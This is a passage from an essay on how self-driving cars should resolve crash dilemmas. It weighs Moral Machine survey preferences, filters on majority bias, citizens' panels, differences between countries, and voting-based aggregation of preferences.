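Harris also objects that the experiment is like trying to find out whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. Paulo and colleagues respond that Harris may be assuming a single true morality for everyone, which some philosophers doubt. A simpler reply is that even one true morality may still allow several rules for cars, just as it allows countries to drive on the left or the right, and preferences are a good way to choose among permissible rules. Harris's comparison is much stronger against a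 poll on whether a homeless man's life matters less than an executive's.

### When the majority is biased

Moral Machine respondents spared executives over homeless people in about two thirds of decisions. If survey results were binding, cars would also have to favor executives over homeless people.

One response is that the preference isn't genuine. Jaques argues that respondents had to choose knowing only the victims' labels, so they could only choose arbitrarily or from bias. The labels are also a poor guide to anyone's value to society. Many homeless people are combat veterans, and the label "criminal" covers both a mass shooter and someone convicted of using marijuana. Respondents who could adjust their results afterwards mostly chose to treat the two groups equally. Hölzer (2025) reports in *Enter Technico* that Bonnefon has said the team included social status to highlight the limits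 of using such experiments to inform policy.

But homeless people's safety shouldn't depend on the wording of a survey. Suppose 95% of the public, after long reflection, still wanted cars to save executives before homeless people. Homeless people could never outvote that majority. The democratic argument is that everyone at risk should have a say because everyone's safety matters. A majority whose authority rests on that principle can't use that authority to make a minority's safety matter less.

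In the 1970s the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave another reason to exclude such preferences. A homeless man's wish to survive is about his own life, while a stranger's wish that executives be saved first is about how much other people's lives should count. If a government counts both kinds of wish, an executive benefits once from his own wish to live and again from the wishes of everyone who thinks highly of executives.

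Dworkin's distinction may exclude too much, because a wish to save children first is also a view about other people's lives. Savulescu and colleagues also worry that future generations may regard even the preference for humans over animals as a prejudice. So there must be a way to tell a prejudice from a defensible priority.

A reasonable test of a rule is whether the people who lose under it could accept the reason for it. An old woman might still reject a rule that puts children first, but it would have protected her when she was a child. A rule that puts executives ahead of homeless people offers most homeless people nothing in return, because they were never executives. This helps explain why people who have thought about the question still disagree about age but mostly agree about status.

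The acceptance argument can't exclude bias in this way. If enough people refused to ride in cars that protected homeless people equally, a government that wanted the cars on the road would have a reason to accommodate their bias. It could try persuasion first. It also seems unlikely that many people would give up robotaxis because the software doesn't distinguish executives from other people.

### Filtering preferences before using them

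The simplest rule is to exclude preferences that violate rights. In the legal version that Paulo and colleagues describe, any preference with majority support in a constitutional democracy can in principle become law unless it violates guaranteed rights. A legislature could list features that the software may not use, as a German commission has already proposed for personal features, and let voters or surveys influence the rest. This would protect homeless people but leave open how to weigh occupants against pedestrians. People would also still disagree about whether the right to equal treatment rules out saving children first.

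Savulescu and colleagues propose a more demanding filter, which they call Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice. It adapts a method of the philosopher John Rawls, in which a person adjusts her moral principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Here the public supplies the judgements, which policymakers and other deliberators compare with the main ethical theories.

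Researchers first discard answers that depend on the wording, the order of the questions or the respondent's mood, and check that respondents had time to think and represent the whole population. Where they can, they also compare what people say with what they do. The deliberators then examine whether ethical theories support the remaining preferences. A popular preference that several theories support has a strong claim to become policy, but they drop one that conflicts with most theories, however popular it is. Public opinion has the most influence where there is reasonable disagreement between the theories.

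Savulescu and colleagues test this on three theories. Kantian ethics holds that people's equal dignity forbids sacrificing some for the good of others. Utilitarianism favours whatever produces the most well-being. Contractualism, in the simplified form they use, favours the rule people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in the crash.

| Preference | Kantian ethics | Utilitarianism | Contractualism |
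|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | Rejects, on a strict reading | Supports | Supports |
| Young over old | Rejects | Supports | Probably supports if the age gap is large |
| Women over men | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

This reasoning excludes the preference for saving women but keeps the preference for saving more people. A strict Kantian would toss a coin to decide between saving one person and saving five, but only two of 109 participants did so in an intensive care study that Savulescu and colleagues cite. Participants also tended to toss a coin between two infants when one would live to 40 and the other to 41. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a car might likewise save a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. Present cars couldn't follow such a rule because, as Hölzer points out, their sensors can't reliably tell anyone's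 age.

The procedure depends on good screening, and Savulescu and colleagues are too lenient with the Moral Machine. They accept its nine preferences as genuine global views, mainly because respondents' age, sex and income made little difference and because pictures and written descriptions produced the same answers. Neither fact shows that volunteers think like people who never visited the website. Many people also change their answers when a survey lets them choose equal treatment, and the screening should catch this kind of instability.

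Savulescu and colleagues don't apply the test to social status, and it may not rule out a preference for saving executives. Kantians would reject that preference, and contractualists probably would too, but a utilitarian might want to save someone whose work benefits many others. Jaques replies that nobody could calculate such benefits, since a young doctor might save the life of a future tyrant. Even so, a homeless man might not want his protection to depend on which theories policymakers consult. Savulescu and colleagues also admit that they have no ready method for handling preferences that some theories support and others reject, such as the preference for saving the young.

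For cases like that one, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair's 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* adds human rights as a tie-breaker. Public opinion and the ethical theories are both divided on age, so the right to equality breaks the tie and the car ignores age. In a review, Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, welcomes the idea but doubts that it adds anything new, because the ethical theories may already contain the same ban on discrimination. He also notes that rights can rule out some policies without identifying the best of those that remain. Tie-breaker may be too weak a role for rights, because a right that matters only when other considerations are balanced gives no protection against a large majority whose view an ethical theory supports.

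Hölzer also thinks the book reverses one of Bigman and Gray's results, and that most people in their follow-up study preferred equal treatment to saving the larger number. That would be surprising, because only a minority chose equal treatment even in the main study, where the wording made it sound more attractive.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

Schmidt and Brändle argue that because people in a liberal democracy hold reasonable but incompatible moral outlooks, a government can't base its rules on just one of them. They would base the rules for self-driving cars on moral beliefs that the different outlooks share, and organise these beliefs through what Rawls called public reason. This means, roughly, that anyone who proposes a rule has to defend it with reasons that others could accept without adopting her religion or philosophy.

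Suppose a minister proposes that cars should save executives first because they contribute more to society. A homeless man has no reason to accept this ranking, so the proposal fails even if most voters support it. If the minister instead proposes that cars should brake whenever braking would prevent a death, a Catholic and an atheist can both agree, perhaps for different reasons.

A rule that cars must save the larger number of people is harder to judge. The appeal to everyone's chance of survival doesn't work for people who never ride in these cars, so the minister would have to offer them a different reason, such as the equal value of each life. Many people would accept it, but not those who think it is wrong to steer a car into a bystander.

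Several rules will probably pass the test, and voters or their representatives can then choose among them. This would give the majority real authority, but only over rules that everyone has some reason to accept. Public reason also relies less on philosophers than the procedure of Savulescu and colleagues, which gives special weight to theories that moral philosophers take seriously, even though few voters have heard of them. The difficulty with public reason is deciding which outlooks count as reasonable. People who lose an argument about public reason often think that the winners defined "reasonable" to suit themselves.

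### Citizens' panels

A citizens' panel could give people time to discuss the issues, which online surveys do not. Savulescu and colleagues want to combine surveys, which reach many people, with small, representative groups that consider a question in depth. Organisers might pick 100 people by lot and have them spend several weekends questioning engineers, cyclists and disabled travellers. The panel would then write recommendations and explain them, and policymakers would have to take these into account.

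The explanations may be the most useful part. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare referendums with collective reflective equilibrium on a question about health care. They argue that referendums often produce coarse results that miss the reasoning behind people's preferences. For example, a vote to save the young wouldn't show whether people cared about the years a child has left or about protecting someone who can't look after herself. The difference matters for a frail woman of 85, who has few years left but may also need protection.

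A panel could also ask, as Jaques wants people to, what life would be like if every car followed a given rule. Jaques thinks this question leads people to options that the Moral Machine left out, such as guardrails, better-placed crossings and clear sightlines around them. For the few crashes that remained, a rule that left the outcome to chance might be fairer than one that decided in advance whom to spare.

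Panels have weaknesses too. The share of a 100-member panel who favour a rule could easily differ from the public's by ten percentage points. If one person in 500 is homeless, a panel of that size drawn purely by lot has about an 82% chance of including no homeless person, so the organisers would need to reserve places for small minorities. The organisers also choose the expert witnesses, which gives them a lot of influence over the result.

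### Whether experts would judge better

If ordinary people's answers are so unreliable, experts could make the decision instead. Milford and colleagues' interviews with 46 experts are the best evidence on how the people who build these cars think about such dilemmas. Of the experts, 33 had worked directly on developing self-driving cars, ten worked in related fields such as traffic control, and three were regulators. Each considered the case of the falling boulder and another in which a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. The interviewers then changed the details to see whether the expert would reconsider.

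Thirteen experts kept their original opinions in both cases and eight changed their minds in both. Another eight changed their minds in only one, and 11 wavered without committing to a new view. The remaining six avoided the question, for example by saying that the car would have time to brake.

Their reasons were as varied as the public's. Seventeen appealed to the number of lives, though not always on moral grounds. One argued that it is safer to steer towards an individual than a group, because a group's movements are harder to predict. Another rejected counting lives, because hospitals don't kill a healthy person to supply organs for ten others. Ten experts gave priority to traffic rules, and some of them would have the car hit a pedestrian who was on the wrong side. Another expert called the idea of a wrong side unethical, because it takes public space away from people.

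Five experts wanted to know what sort of people the pedestrians were. One asked how valuable each was to society and how badly others would miss them. This is close to the reasoning behind saving executives over homeless people, even though these specialists had plenty of time to answer. The interviewers asked different people different follow-up questions, and almost all of the experts worked in Western countries, so the counts can't show how common each view is among engineers. Still, the answers show that experts in self-driving cars disagree with each other and can be biased.

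Paulo and colleagues cite research in which the order and wording of questions influenced moral philosophers' judgements too. Savulescu and colleagues warn that relying on philosophers' intuitions alone would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Philosophers would be useful to a panel or a parliament because they are probably better than most people at noticing when an argument would also justify absurd conclusions, but that skill doesn't make their first reactions more trustworthy than anyone else's.

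Engineers do know more about what a car can detect and what is likely to happen after it swerves. Hölzer argues that cars should brake by default in a crash dilemma, because other road users may react unpredictably to a swerve and the car may hit someone it hasn't detected. A panel or a parliament should take that argument seriously, but engineers have no special authority to decide how much danger the person in front of the car should bear to spare everyone else the uncertain risk of a swerve.

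## How preferences differ between countries, and whether cars should differ too

Any panel or parliament that sets a rule for self-driving cars belongs to one country, while manufacturers hope to sell the same car in dozens. If people in different countries want different things from the car, perhaps it should follow different rules in each. The best-known evidence that preferences differ is the Moral Machine's division of the world into three moral regions, but this division makes the differences look larger than they are.

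### Three groups of countries

Awad and colleagues used visitors' internet addresses to work out which country each of them was in. They took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, calculated the nine AMCEs separately for each country, and then standardised them:

standardised score = (country's AMCE − average AMCE across countries) ÷ standard deviation across countries

The standard deviation measures how widely the countries spread around their average. Suppose the AMCE for sparing the young averages 0.50 across countries, with a standard deviation of 0.05 (both figures are invented). A country at 0.42 then scores −1.6 and a country at 0.58 scores +1.6. Respondents in both countries favour the young, sparing the younger group in 71% of decisions in the first and 79% in the second. A chart of these scores still puts the countries on opposite sides of zero, because zero marks the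 average across countries rather than indifference between young and old.

Standardising stops the preferences that vary most from dominating the comparison. But if countries hardly vary on staying in lane, a tiny difference on that preference can count as much as a large difference on age.

The researchers measured how much two countries differed by squaring the difference between them on each of the nine scores, adding the squares and taking the square root of the total. Their clustering program started with 130 groups of one country each, then repeatedly merged the two groups whose merger would add least to the variation within groups. The resulting tree had three main branches.

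The Western branch includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern branch includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern branch includes Latin America, France and several territories with historical ties to France. A program like this will build a tree from any data, so the branches alone don't prove that there are three moralities. But they roughly match a map of cultural values that political scientists drew from other surveys. The same three branches also appeared among respondents who looked only at the pictures and not at the written descriptions.

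Compared with the other clusters, Eastern countries favoured the young and people of higher status less strongly, while Southern countries favoured them more strongly. Southern countries also favoured women and fit people more strongly, and humans over pets less strongly. On average, all the clusters favoured pedestrians over occupants about equally, and the same was true of people crossing legally over people crossing illegally.

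Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* said that people in the Eastern cluster were more likely to prefer saving older people over the young. Standardised scores are easy to misread this way. Awad and colleagues plotted the AMCE for age in 87 countries, including China, Japan, South Korea and India, and the values run from roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Respondents in all of these countries therefore spared the younger group in about 70% to 80% of decisions. Savulescu and colleagues describe the result better when they write that people worldwide shared the nine preferences and that the clusters weighted them differently.

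Only the strong worldwide preferences can safely be assumed to hold in every country. The worldwide AMCE for sparing pedestrians over occupants is just 0.10, so a country a little below average might not favour pedestrians at all. Quartz reports rankings of 117 countries in which Japan comes first for sparing pedestrians and China 116th. Both belong to the Eastern cluster, so a regulator in Beijing would learn very little from the Eastern average. Countries also differ on sparing people who cross legally, for which China ranks 9th and India 97th.

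The smallest samples are another reason for caution. If 101 people each finished one session, they made about 200 decisions about age, which gives their country's AMCE a margin of error of about ±0.12. That is more than half the gap between the highest and lowest countries.

### What goes with a country's answers

Awad and colleagues then compared each country's answers with other facts about that country. A correlation of 1 means two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

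| Fact about the country | What it goes with in the Moral Machine | Correlation | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater cultural distance from the United States | Answers less like American ones | 0.49 | 72 |
| Greater income inequality | Sparing people of higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Higher income per person | Sparing people who cross legally | 0.34 | 110 |
| Stronger rule of law | Sparing people who cross legally | 0.30 | 122 |
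| Better health and survival of women relative to men | Sparing women | 0.29 | 104 |

Respondents in individualistic countries also had stronger preferences for saving more people and for saving the young, with correlations between 0.4 and 0.5. The researchers took their measure of cultural distance from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They see its match with their own results as a sign that their volunteers' answers contain real information about countries. That seems right, since careless answers would not match a separate survey.

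These correlations are moderate. Squaring 0.41 gives about 0.17, so inequality accounts for roughly a sixth of the variation in how countries rank on status. The 98 countries are also not independent pieces of evidence. Many Latin American countries, for example, share a language, a colonial history and high inequality, any of which could explain their answers. The results held after Awad and colleagues allowed for several other factors, but the researchers did not claim to have found the causes.

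They offer two explanations for the inequality result, and the correlation fits both. People who see rich and poor treated unequally every day may come to see them as unequal, or a society's general attitude to equality may shape both its incomes and its people's answers. Takaguchi and colleagues also could not determine why their Japanese respondents were much keener than the British to put pedestrians first. They suggest a strong sense of social responsibility in Japan, recent news coverage of elderly drivers hitting pedestrians, or lower car ownership. A preference caused by recent news could fade within a few years, which would make it a poor basis for a national rule.

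A correlation between countries also doesn't show how individuals within a country differ. Respondents in unequal countries spared executives more often, but rich people in those countries didn't necessarily do so more than poor people. Across the whole experiment, respondents' own incomes barely affected their answers.

The kind of people who found the website may also differ between countries. The Moral Machine was available in ten languages, but not in Hindi, Indonesian, Turkish or Urdu. Indian visitors had to read English or another foreign language, or rely on the pictures. The Indian sample therefore probably comes from a much narrower slice of society than the French one, and part of the apparent difference between India and France may be a difference between graduates and everybody else.

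### Where countries agree

A separate part of the Moral Machine website asked visitors to judge three versions of the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about killing one person to save several. None of them involved cars. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people, with at least 200 in each country.

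In all three versions, a runaway railway wagon is about to kill five people, and a man in blue can save them, but one other person will die. In "Switch", he diverts the wagon onto a side track where one person is standing. In "Loop", the side track curves back towards the five, so they survive only because the wagon hits the one person and stops. In "Footbridge", he pushes a large person off a bridge into the wagon's path. On average across countries, 81% of respondents thought he should act in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge.

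The order was the same in all 42 countries. The researchers infer that it comes from the way human minds work rather than from local custom. The evidence for a shared order is very good, but the participants were also alike in other ways. Of those who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Young, college-educated people in different countries may agree with each other more than their grandparents would.

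Willingness to sacrifice one person varied a good deal between countries. Americans were among the most willing in the West, and Chinese and Japanese respondents were among the least willing in the East, so earlier studies that compared only the United States with China or Japan probably exaggerated the gap between East and West. Countries that rank the scenarios in the same order may still end up with different laws. Support for pushing the man in Footbridge averaged 51% and differed widely between countries, so a majority must have supported it in some countries and not in others.

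The best predictor of a country's willingness to sacrifice one person to save five was relational mobility, meaning how easily people in a society can make new friends and leave old ones. The correlation was between 0.56 and 0.67 in the 23 countries with data. Awad and colleagues suggest that people distrust anyone who approves of such a sacrifice, and that being distrusted is worse where friends are hard to replace. If this is right, some of the reluctance in East Asia comes from people's concern about how they look to others. They might not object to software that made the sacrifice, since nobody would think less of them for it.

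Somebody is certain to die in trolley problems and crash dilemmas, but not in ordinary traffic, and people answer questions about the two differently. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked almost 11,000 people in eight countries with different cultural backgrounds how cars should divide risk.

They had developed their method in a survey of 1,807 Germans, described in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024). Each person saw a self-driving car between two other vehicles and could slide it left or right in 99 steps. Moving closer to one vehicle made a collision with it more likely, and the middle position had the lowest total chance of a crash. Any collision would kill everyone involved. Respondents kept the car further from the vehicle with more people in it, even when they imagined riding in the self-driving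 car and so increased their own risk.

Krügel and Uhl put the sliding-car scenario to people in eight countries and got very similar answers. In every country, the vast majority considered both how likely a collision was and how bad it would be, and the balance they struck hardly varied between countries. Respondents in all eight countries did not want cyclists to have more protection than their greater vulnerability justified. The gap between the rule people approve of and the car they want for themselves also disappeared in every country.

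### Why dilemmas and risks give different pictures

Forced choices partly explain the differences between countries, because they make a slight preference look absolute. Suppose everyone in country A values a person on the car's left 5% more than a person on its right, and everyone in country B does the reverse. If a survey asks which of the two the car should hit, the countries will appear completely opposed.

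Now let the car drive between the same two people, and suppose the chance of hitting either of them falls by a fifth with every extra ten centimetres of distance. The car should minimise

risk = w₁e^(−kd₁) + w₂e^(−kd₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on the two people, d₁ and d₂ are their distances from the car in centimetres, and k is about 0.022. If the total space is fixed, the risk is lowest when

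d₁ − d₂ = ln(w₁/w₂) ÷ k

If the weights differ by 5%, the car drives 1.1 centimetres to the right of the middle in country A and 1.1 centimetres to the left of it in country B, a difference of 2.2 centimetres that nobody would notice.

People may also be more willing to sacrifice themselves when death is only a possibility. Krügel and Uhl compare this to entering a burning building to rescue a child, which someone might do with a fair chance of getting out but not if death were certain. The Moral Machine's car had no brakes, so participants couldn't choose to stop it. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey of the debate, reports research in which participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this produced the best result. People who might disagree about whom a car should kill can therefore still agree that it should brake.

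The agreement in the eight countries covers fewer questions than the Moral Machine did, however. Respondents with the slider considered how many people were in each vehicle and whether one of the road users was a cyclist. They did not weigh a pensioner against a child or an executive against a homeless man, the comparisons on which countries differ most. But present cars can count people and recognise a bicycle, while they cannot recognise an executive. On the things cars can act on, there is better evidence that countries agree than that they disagree.

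People who want similar behaviour from a car may still trust different cars. In *Trust in Moral Machines*, Teychenié, Cloarec and Meyer-Waarden (2026) surveyed 300 people in each of the United States, Mexico and China, one country from each cluster. Each person read one of eight descriptions, chosen at random. The car had either driver assistance (Level 2) or full automation under all conditions (Level 5), and was either self-protective or casualty-minimising. The accidents were either mild or severe. Respondents then rated how far they trusted the car to perform well.

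When accidents were severe, people in the United States and Mexico trusted full automation more than driver assistance, and casualty-minimising software widened that gap. In China, the software widened the gap only when accidents were mild, and it reduced trust when they were severe.

This is the clearest sign that the same moral programming can have opposite effects in different places, but the evidence isn't very strong. Only about 37 people per country read each description, which is few for a pattern that depends on three factors at once. China also may not represent the whole Eastern cluster, since its preferences about pedestrians are so far from Japan's. And people can approve of a car's ethics without trusting it to perform. A Chinese respondent could think it right to save the larger number but doubt that software could do so in a bad crash. A company might respond by explaining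 its cars differently in Shanghai and Chicago, without programming them differently.

### What disagreement doesn't prove

Disagreement between societies does not imply that there is no right answer, or that outsiders should leave each society alone, though people often draw these conclusions.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that no universally accepted moral framework can guide self-driving cars. It also notes that its own ethical analysis relies mainly on Western philosophy and could marginalise traditions that matter in China or Japan. These are fair points about what people accept, but moral relativism is the much stronger claim that a rule is right in a society because that society accepts it. When engineers in two countries disagree about whether a bridge will hold, we don't conclude that both are right. Moral questions may be different, but showing that they are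 would take an argument, which a survey does not provide.

Some of the disagreement may not be moral. Even if everyone in the world believed that people who take needless risks have a weaker claim to protection, respondents would judge a jaywalker differently depending on where they live. Crossing illegally is a needless risk in a city with working signals on every corner, but it is how people get to work in a city where the nearest crossing is a kilometre away and its lights are broken. This could explain the link between weak institutions and tolerance of illegal crossing.

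Relativism is also hard to reconcile with concern for minorities. If a majority's acceptance makes a rule right, then a homeless man who objects to cars that save executives first is mistaken by definition, and he would become correct only if the majority came to agree with him.

Toleration means leaving alone something one believes to be wrong. Relativists don't need it to accept a foreign rule, because they think the rule is right for the people who live there. The Norwegian government could think another country's rule for cars unjust and still not interfere, because the people there are entitled to run their own roads or because interference would make things worse. But toleration only requires outsiders not to interfere. A carmaker that writes the unjust rule into its software is helping to carry it out, and can't excuse itself by saying that it respects other cultures.

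### The case for local rules

The best argument for local rules is self-government, and it doesn't depend on relativism. The people who live in a place bear nearly all the risk from its traffic. In his doctoral thesis, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel (2024) argues that citizens should have a say in how cars distribute risk because they take part in traffic. By that reasoning, Osaka's residents have a much better claim than Ohio's to decide the rules for Osaka's streets. They are entitled to choose among several defensible rules, even if they haven't found the one correct rule.

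Traffic law already differs between countries, and the closest precedent for self-driving cars is the rules for overtaking bicycles. In towns, German law requires drivers to leave a cyclist at least 1.5 metres, while French law requires 1 metre. The two democracies divide risk between cyclists and drivers differently, and hardly anyone thinks that one of them must be violating cyclists' rights. Speed limits are a less close precedent, though they also involve a trade-off, because a higher limit saves drivers time and puts pedestrians in more danger. Driving on the left or the right is a weak precedent, since neither side of the road favours anybody.

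According to the law firm CMS (2025), the law on self-driving cars also differs widely between countries and even within the United States, where Texas gives companies more freedom than California does.

Acceptance and safety are further reasons to adapt cars to local driving. Drivers in some cities expect others to push into small gaps, so a car that waits may surprise the driver behind it. Experts quoted in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) favoured cars that follow local norms when yielding, but they would uphold the legal standard where local habits are unsafe. That limit is sensible. In a city where drivers rarely stop at crossings, a car should still stop, but it should brake early and warn the driver behind.

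If people in eight countries want nearly the same balance between the chance of a crash and its severity, one setting might be enough for most of them to accept self-driving cars. The principle of self-government could still justify letting each country adopt that setting separately.

### Where local rules go wrong

Local preferences may reflect local injustice. Respondents in more unequal countries were more inclined to spare executives over homeless people. Software that copied each country's answers would give homeless people the least protection in the places where they probably already have the least. Self-government can't justify this, because it rests on the idea that everyone who bears the risk counts.

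An unjust history is not enough reason, though, to reject a preference. The preference for sparing women was weaker in countries where women's health and survival are worse. Awad and colleagues suggest that where people value women's lives less, they are less ready to treat men as expendable. Yet a car that followed the preferences of such a country would come closer to treating men and women equally than one that followed those of a country with a better record. A rule has to be judged by how it affects the people subject to it, and an unjust origin is at most a reason to examine the rule more closely.

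People within each country also disagree. Suppose two countries have equal populations. In one, 55% of people want rule A and 45% want rule B, and in the other the percentages are reversed. Separate rules would give 55% of all these people what they want, while a single rule would give it to 50%, so the extra work of maintaining two rules would satisfy only one more person in 20. If the majorities were 90%, separate rules would satisfy 90% and a single rule still only 50%, and the case for local rules would be very strong.

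On age, real countries look more like the first pair. They differed by at most about ten percentage points in how often their respondents spared the young, while 20% to 30% of the decisions within each country spared older people instead. National borders also don't always match cultural ones. *Ethnic cultural influences on driving risk* compares the accident risk of Cantonese, Hakka and Hoklo drivers, three cultural groups within China. If rules should differ because cultures do, it is hard to see why they should be set by country. But separate rules for each cultural group would be impossible on a shared street, where the driver, the cyclist and the child on the pavement may each belong to a different group.

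Finally, a local rule binds people who had no part in making it, including tourists and the many permanent residents who can't vote. Defenders of local rules can reply that visitors already have to obey foreign speed limits, and that nobody has to visit. This is a good answer for tourists but a much weaker one for a foreign care worker who has lived in a city for 20 years and crosses its roads every day. She is as much at risk as any citizen, so she should have a voice in the rule even if she can't vote, and a citizens' panel could easily include her.

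### One car across the Rhine

A car can cross the Rhine from Kehl in Germany to Strasbourg in France in minutes. Quartz reports that France ranked second among countries in the preference for sparing women over men, while Germany ranked 74th.

The software could change its rules when the car crosses a border. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes an existing proposal for a planner that scores each possible path on several ethical measures, including total risk, protection of whoever is worst off, equal treatment, and responsibility for the danger. Regional guidelines determine how much each measure counts, so the car could use German weights in Kehl and French weights in Strasbourg.

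Suppose both countries had told manufacturers to copy their Moral Machine results, and that the car could reliably tell men from women. When a couple walking across the bridge towards France reaches the halfway point, the car begins to give the woman's safety more weight and the man's less. Neither of them has done anything to justify the change, and he is no better able to withstand a collision than he was a moment ago. The only explanation anyone could give him is that Moral Machine respondents in France made different choices from those in the country he just left.

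A cyclist crossing the same bridge also loses something, because on the French side the car may legally pass half a metre closer to her. She may dislike this, but a French minister could at least give her a reason, such as that on narrow streets a wider gap would leave traffic stuck behind every bicycle. The rule applies to anyone who cycles, including the minister, and the cyclist can learn about it before she sets off.

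A self-driving car should follow the ethical rules of the country it is driving in, as it does with speed limits, rather than those of the country it comes from. If cars kept their home rules, a pedestrian in Strasbourg would face German, French and Belgian rules at a single crossing, with no way of knowing which applied to the car in front of him. Local rules would subject a German owner to French ethics, but he chose to drive into France, whereas the pedestrian never agreed to any foreign rules. Near the border, a car will sometimes plan a path that starts in Germany and ends in France, since at 50 kilometres an hour it covers about 42 metres in three seconds. The natural solution is to apply the rules of the country where the person in danger is.

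Both countries also help make common rules. According to S&P Global, the United Nations forum on vehicle regulations has adopted a global framework for automated driving. All About Industries' *UN Releases Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that manufacturers must provide evidence that their systems are free from unacceptable risks. The word "unacceptable" leaves much room for national differences in how cars weigh one person against another. A common minimum standard could limit those differences by barring software everywhere from using sex or social status. Cars would then value the man on the bridge equally in Strasbourg and Kehl, while France could keep its half metre.

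## Combining preferences that conflict

Even when a country sets its own rule for self-driving cars, its people will disagree about what that rule should be. The country therefore needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision. Majority voting, the obvious candidate, works well when there are only two options, but a car in an emergency usually has more.

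### When majority voting goes in a circle

Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a car with one occupant. The car can brake in its lane and hit the cyclist, cross the centre line and hit an oncoming van, or steer into a barrier, which is the most dangerous choice for its occupant. The public divides into three equal groups.

| What the group cares about most | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
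|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the car's occupant | Brake | Van | Barrier |
| Protecting people without a shell | Van | Barrier | Brake |
| Not endangering anyone new | Barrier | Brake | Van |

Each ranking makes sense by itself, but two thirds of the public prefer braking to hitting the van, two thirds prefer hitting the van to hitting the barrier, and two thirds prefer hitting the barrier to braking. Whatever the car does, two thirds of the public would rather it had done something else. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the 18th-century French philosopher who described it.

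A program might compare the paths two at a time and keep the winner. If it starts with braking and the van, braking wins and then loses to the barrier. If it starts with the van and the barrier, the van wins and then loses to braking. Who gets hurt would depend on the order in which the software happened to list the paths.

Giving points for each place in a ranking avoids the circle, but adding nearly identical options can then change the winner even if no voter's opinion changes. Under the Borda count, the last of five options gets 0 points and the first gets 4. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that is easy to adapt to cars. Suppose the software has generated three nearly identical paths into the barrier, as well as braking and the van. Half the voters rank the three barrier paths first, then braking, then the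 van. The other half rank braking first, then the van, then the barrier paths in the same order. Counting each half as one ballot, the best barrier path gets 4 + 2 = 6 points and braking gets 1 + 4 = 5, so the car hits the barrier. If the software had generated only one barrier path, that path would get 2 + 0 = 2 points and braking would get 1 + 2 = 3, so the car would brake.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that faults like these can't all be avoided. Suppose a method must turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking. It must rank braking above the van if everyone does, and its ordering of those two must depend only on how people order them, not on what they think of the barrier. The only methods that meet these conditions make one person a dictator, whose ranking always prevails.

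The cycle is a fault of majority voting, and Arrow's theorem shows that every other way of combining rankings has faults too. Collective decisions can still be meaningful, because a method can also use how strongly people feel, which rankings leave out, and because some questions don't produce cycles. For example, most people probably have an ideal distance for a car to keep from a cyclist, and like other distances less the further they are from it. In that case, the median person's ideal beats every other distance in a majority vote.

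### An average of 1.3 million voters

Noothigattu and colleagues, including several of the Moral Machine researchers, built a four-step voting system for crash dilemmas. The system relies on strength of preference.

1. People compare pairs of outcomes. The team used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine, about 14 each. A list of 23 numbers, x, describes each outcome: whether the victims are in the car or on foot, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 characters, and how many there are in total.
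2. A program fits 23 weights, β, to each voter. Her score for an outcome is β·x, which means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The program assumes some random variation around this score and picks the weights that make her actual answers most likely.
3. The program averages the weights of all N voters.
4. In a crash, the car scores each available outcome with the average weights and chooses the highest.

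In symbols, the chance that a voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

P(x over z) = Φ(β·x − β·z)

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%. The average is

β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) ÷ N

and the car picks the outcome with the highest β̄·x. Averaging beforehand saves the car from having to consult 1.3 million sets of weights in a crash. Noothigattu and colleagues meant the vote as a last resort, for cases in which the car can't avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

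They also proved a theorem that seems to avoid the problem of choosing a voting rule. In the electorate that the average weights describe, the outcome with the highest score wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never makes an option lose because somebody ranked it higher. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, including the Borda count and simply counting first choices. They also proved that, under the Borda count, dropping losing options doesn't change the winner in this electorate, so the extra barrier paths would do no harm.

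Arrow's theorem still holds, and the system avoids cycles only because step 3 removes the disagreement before any vote takes place. Everyone in the averaged electorate has the same weights, and their votes differ only through random variation. If each group in the cyclist example scores its choices 2, 1 and 0, every manoeuvre averages 1, so the system would treat the public as indifferent even though every member has a definite preference.

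Averaging can also reverse a majority. In this invented case, the car must kill either one pedestrian or its one occupant.

| Voter | Weight on the pedestrian's death | Weight on the occupant's death | Whom the car should kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1 | −6 | Pedestrian |
| Ben | −2 | −1 | Occupant |
| Carla | −2 | −1 | Occupant |
| Average | −1.67 | −2.67 | Pedestrian |

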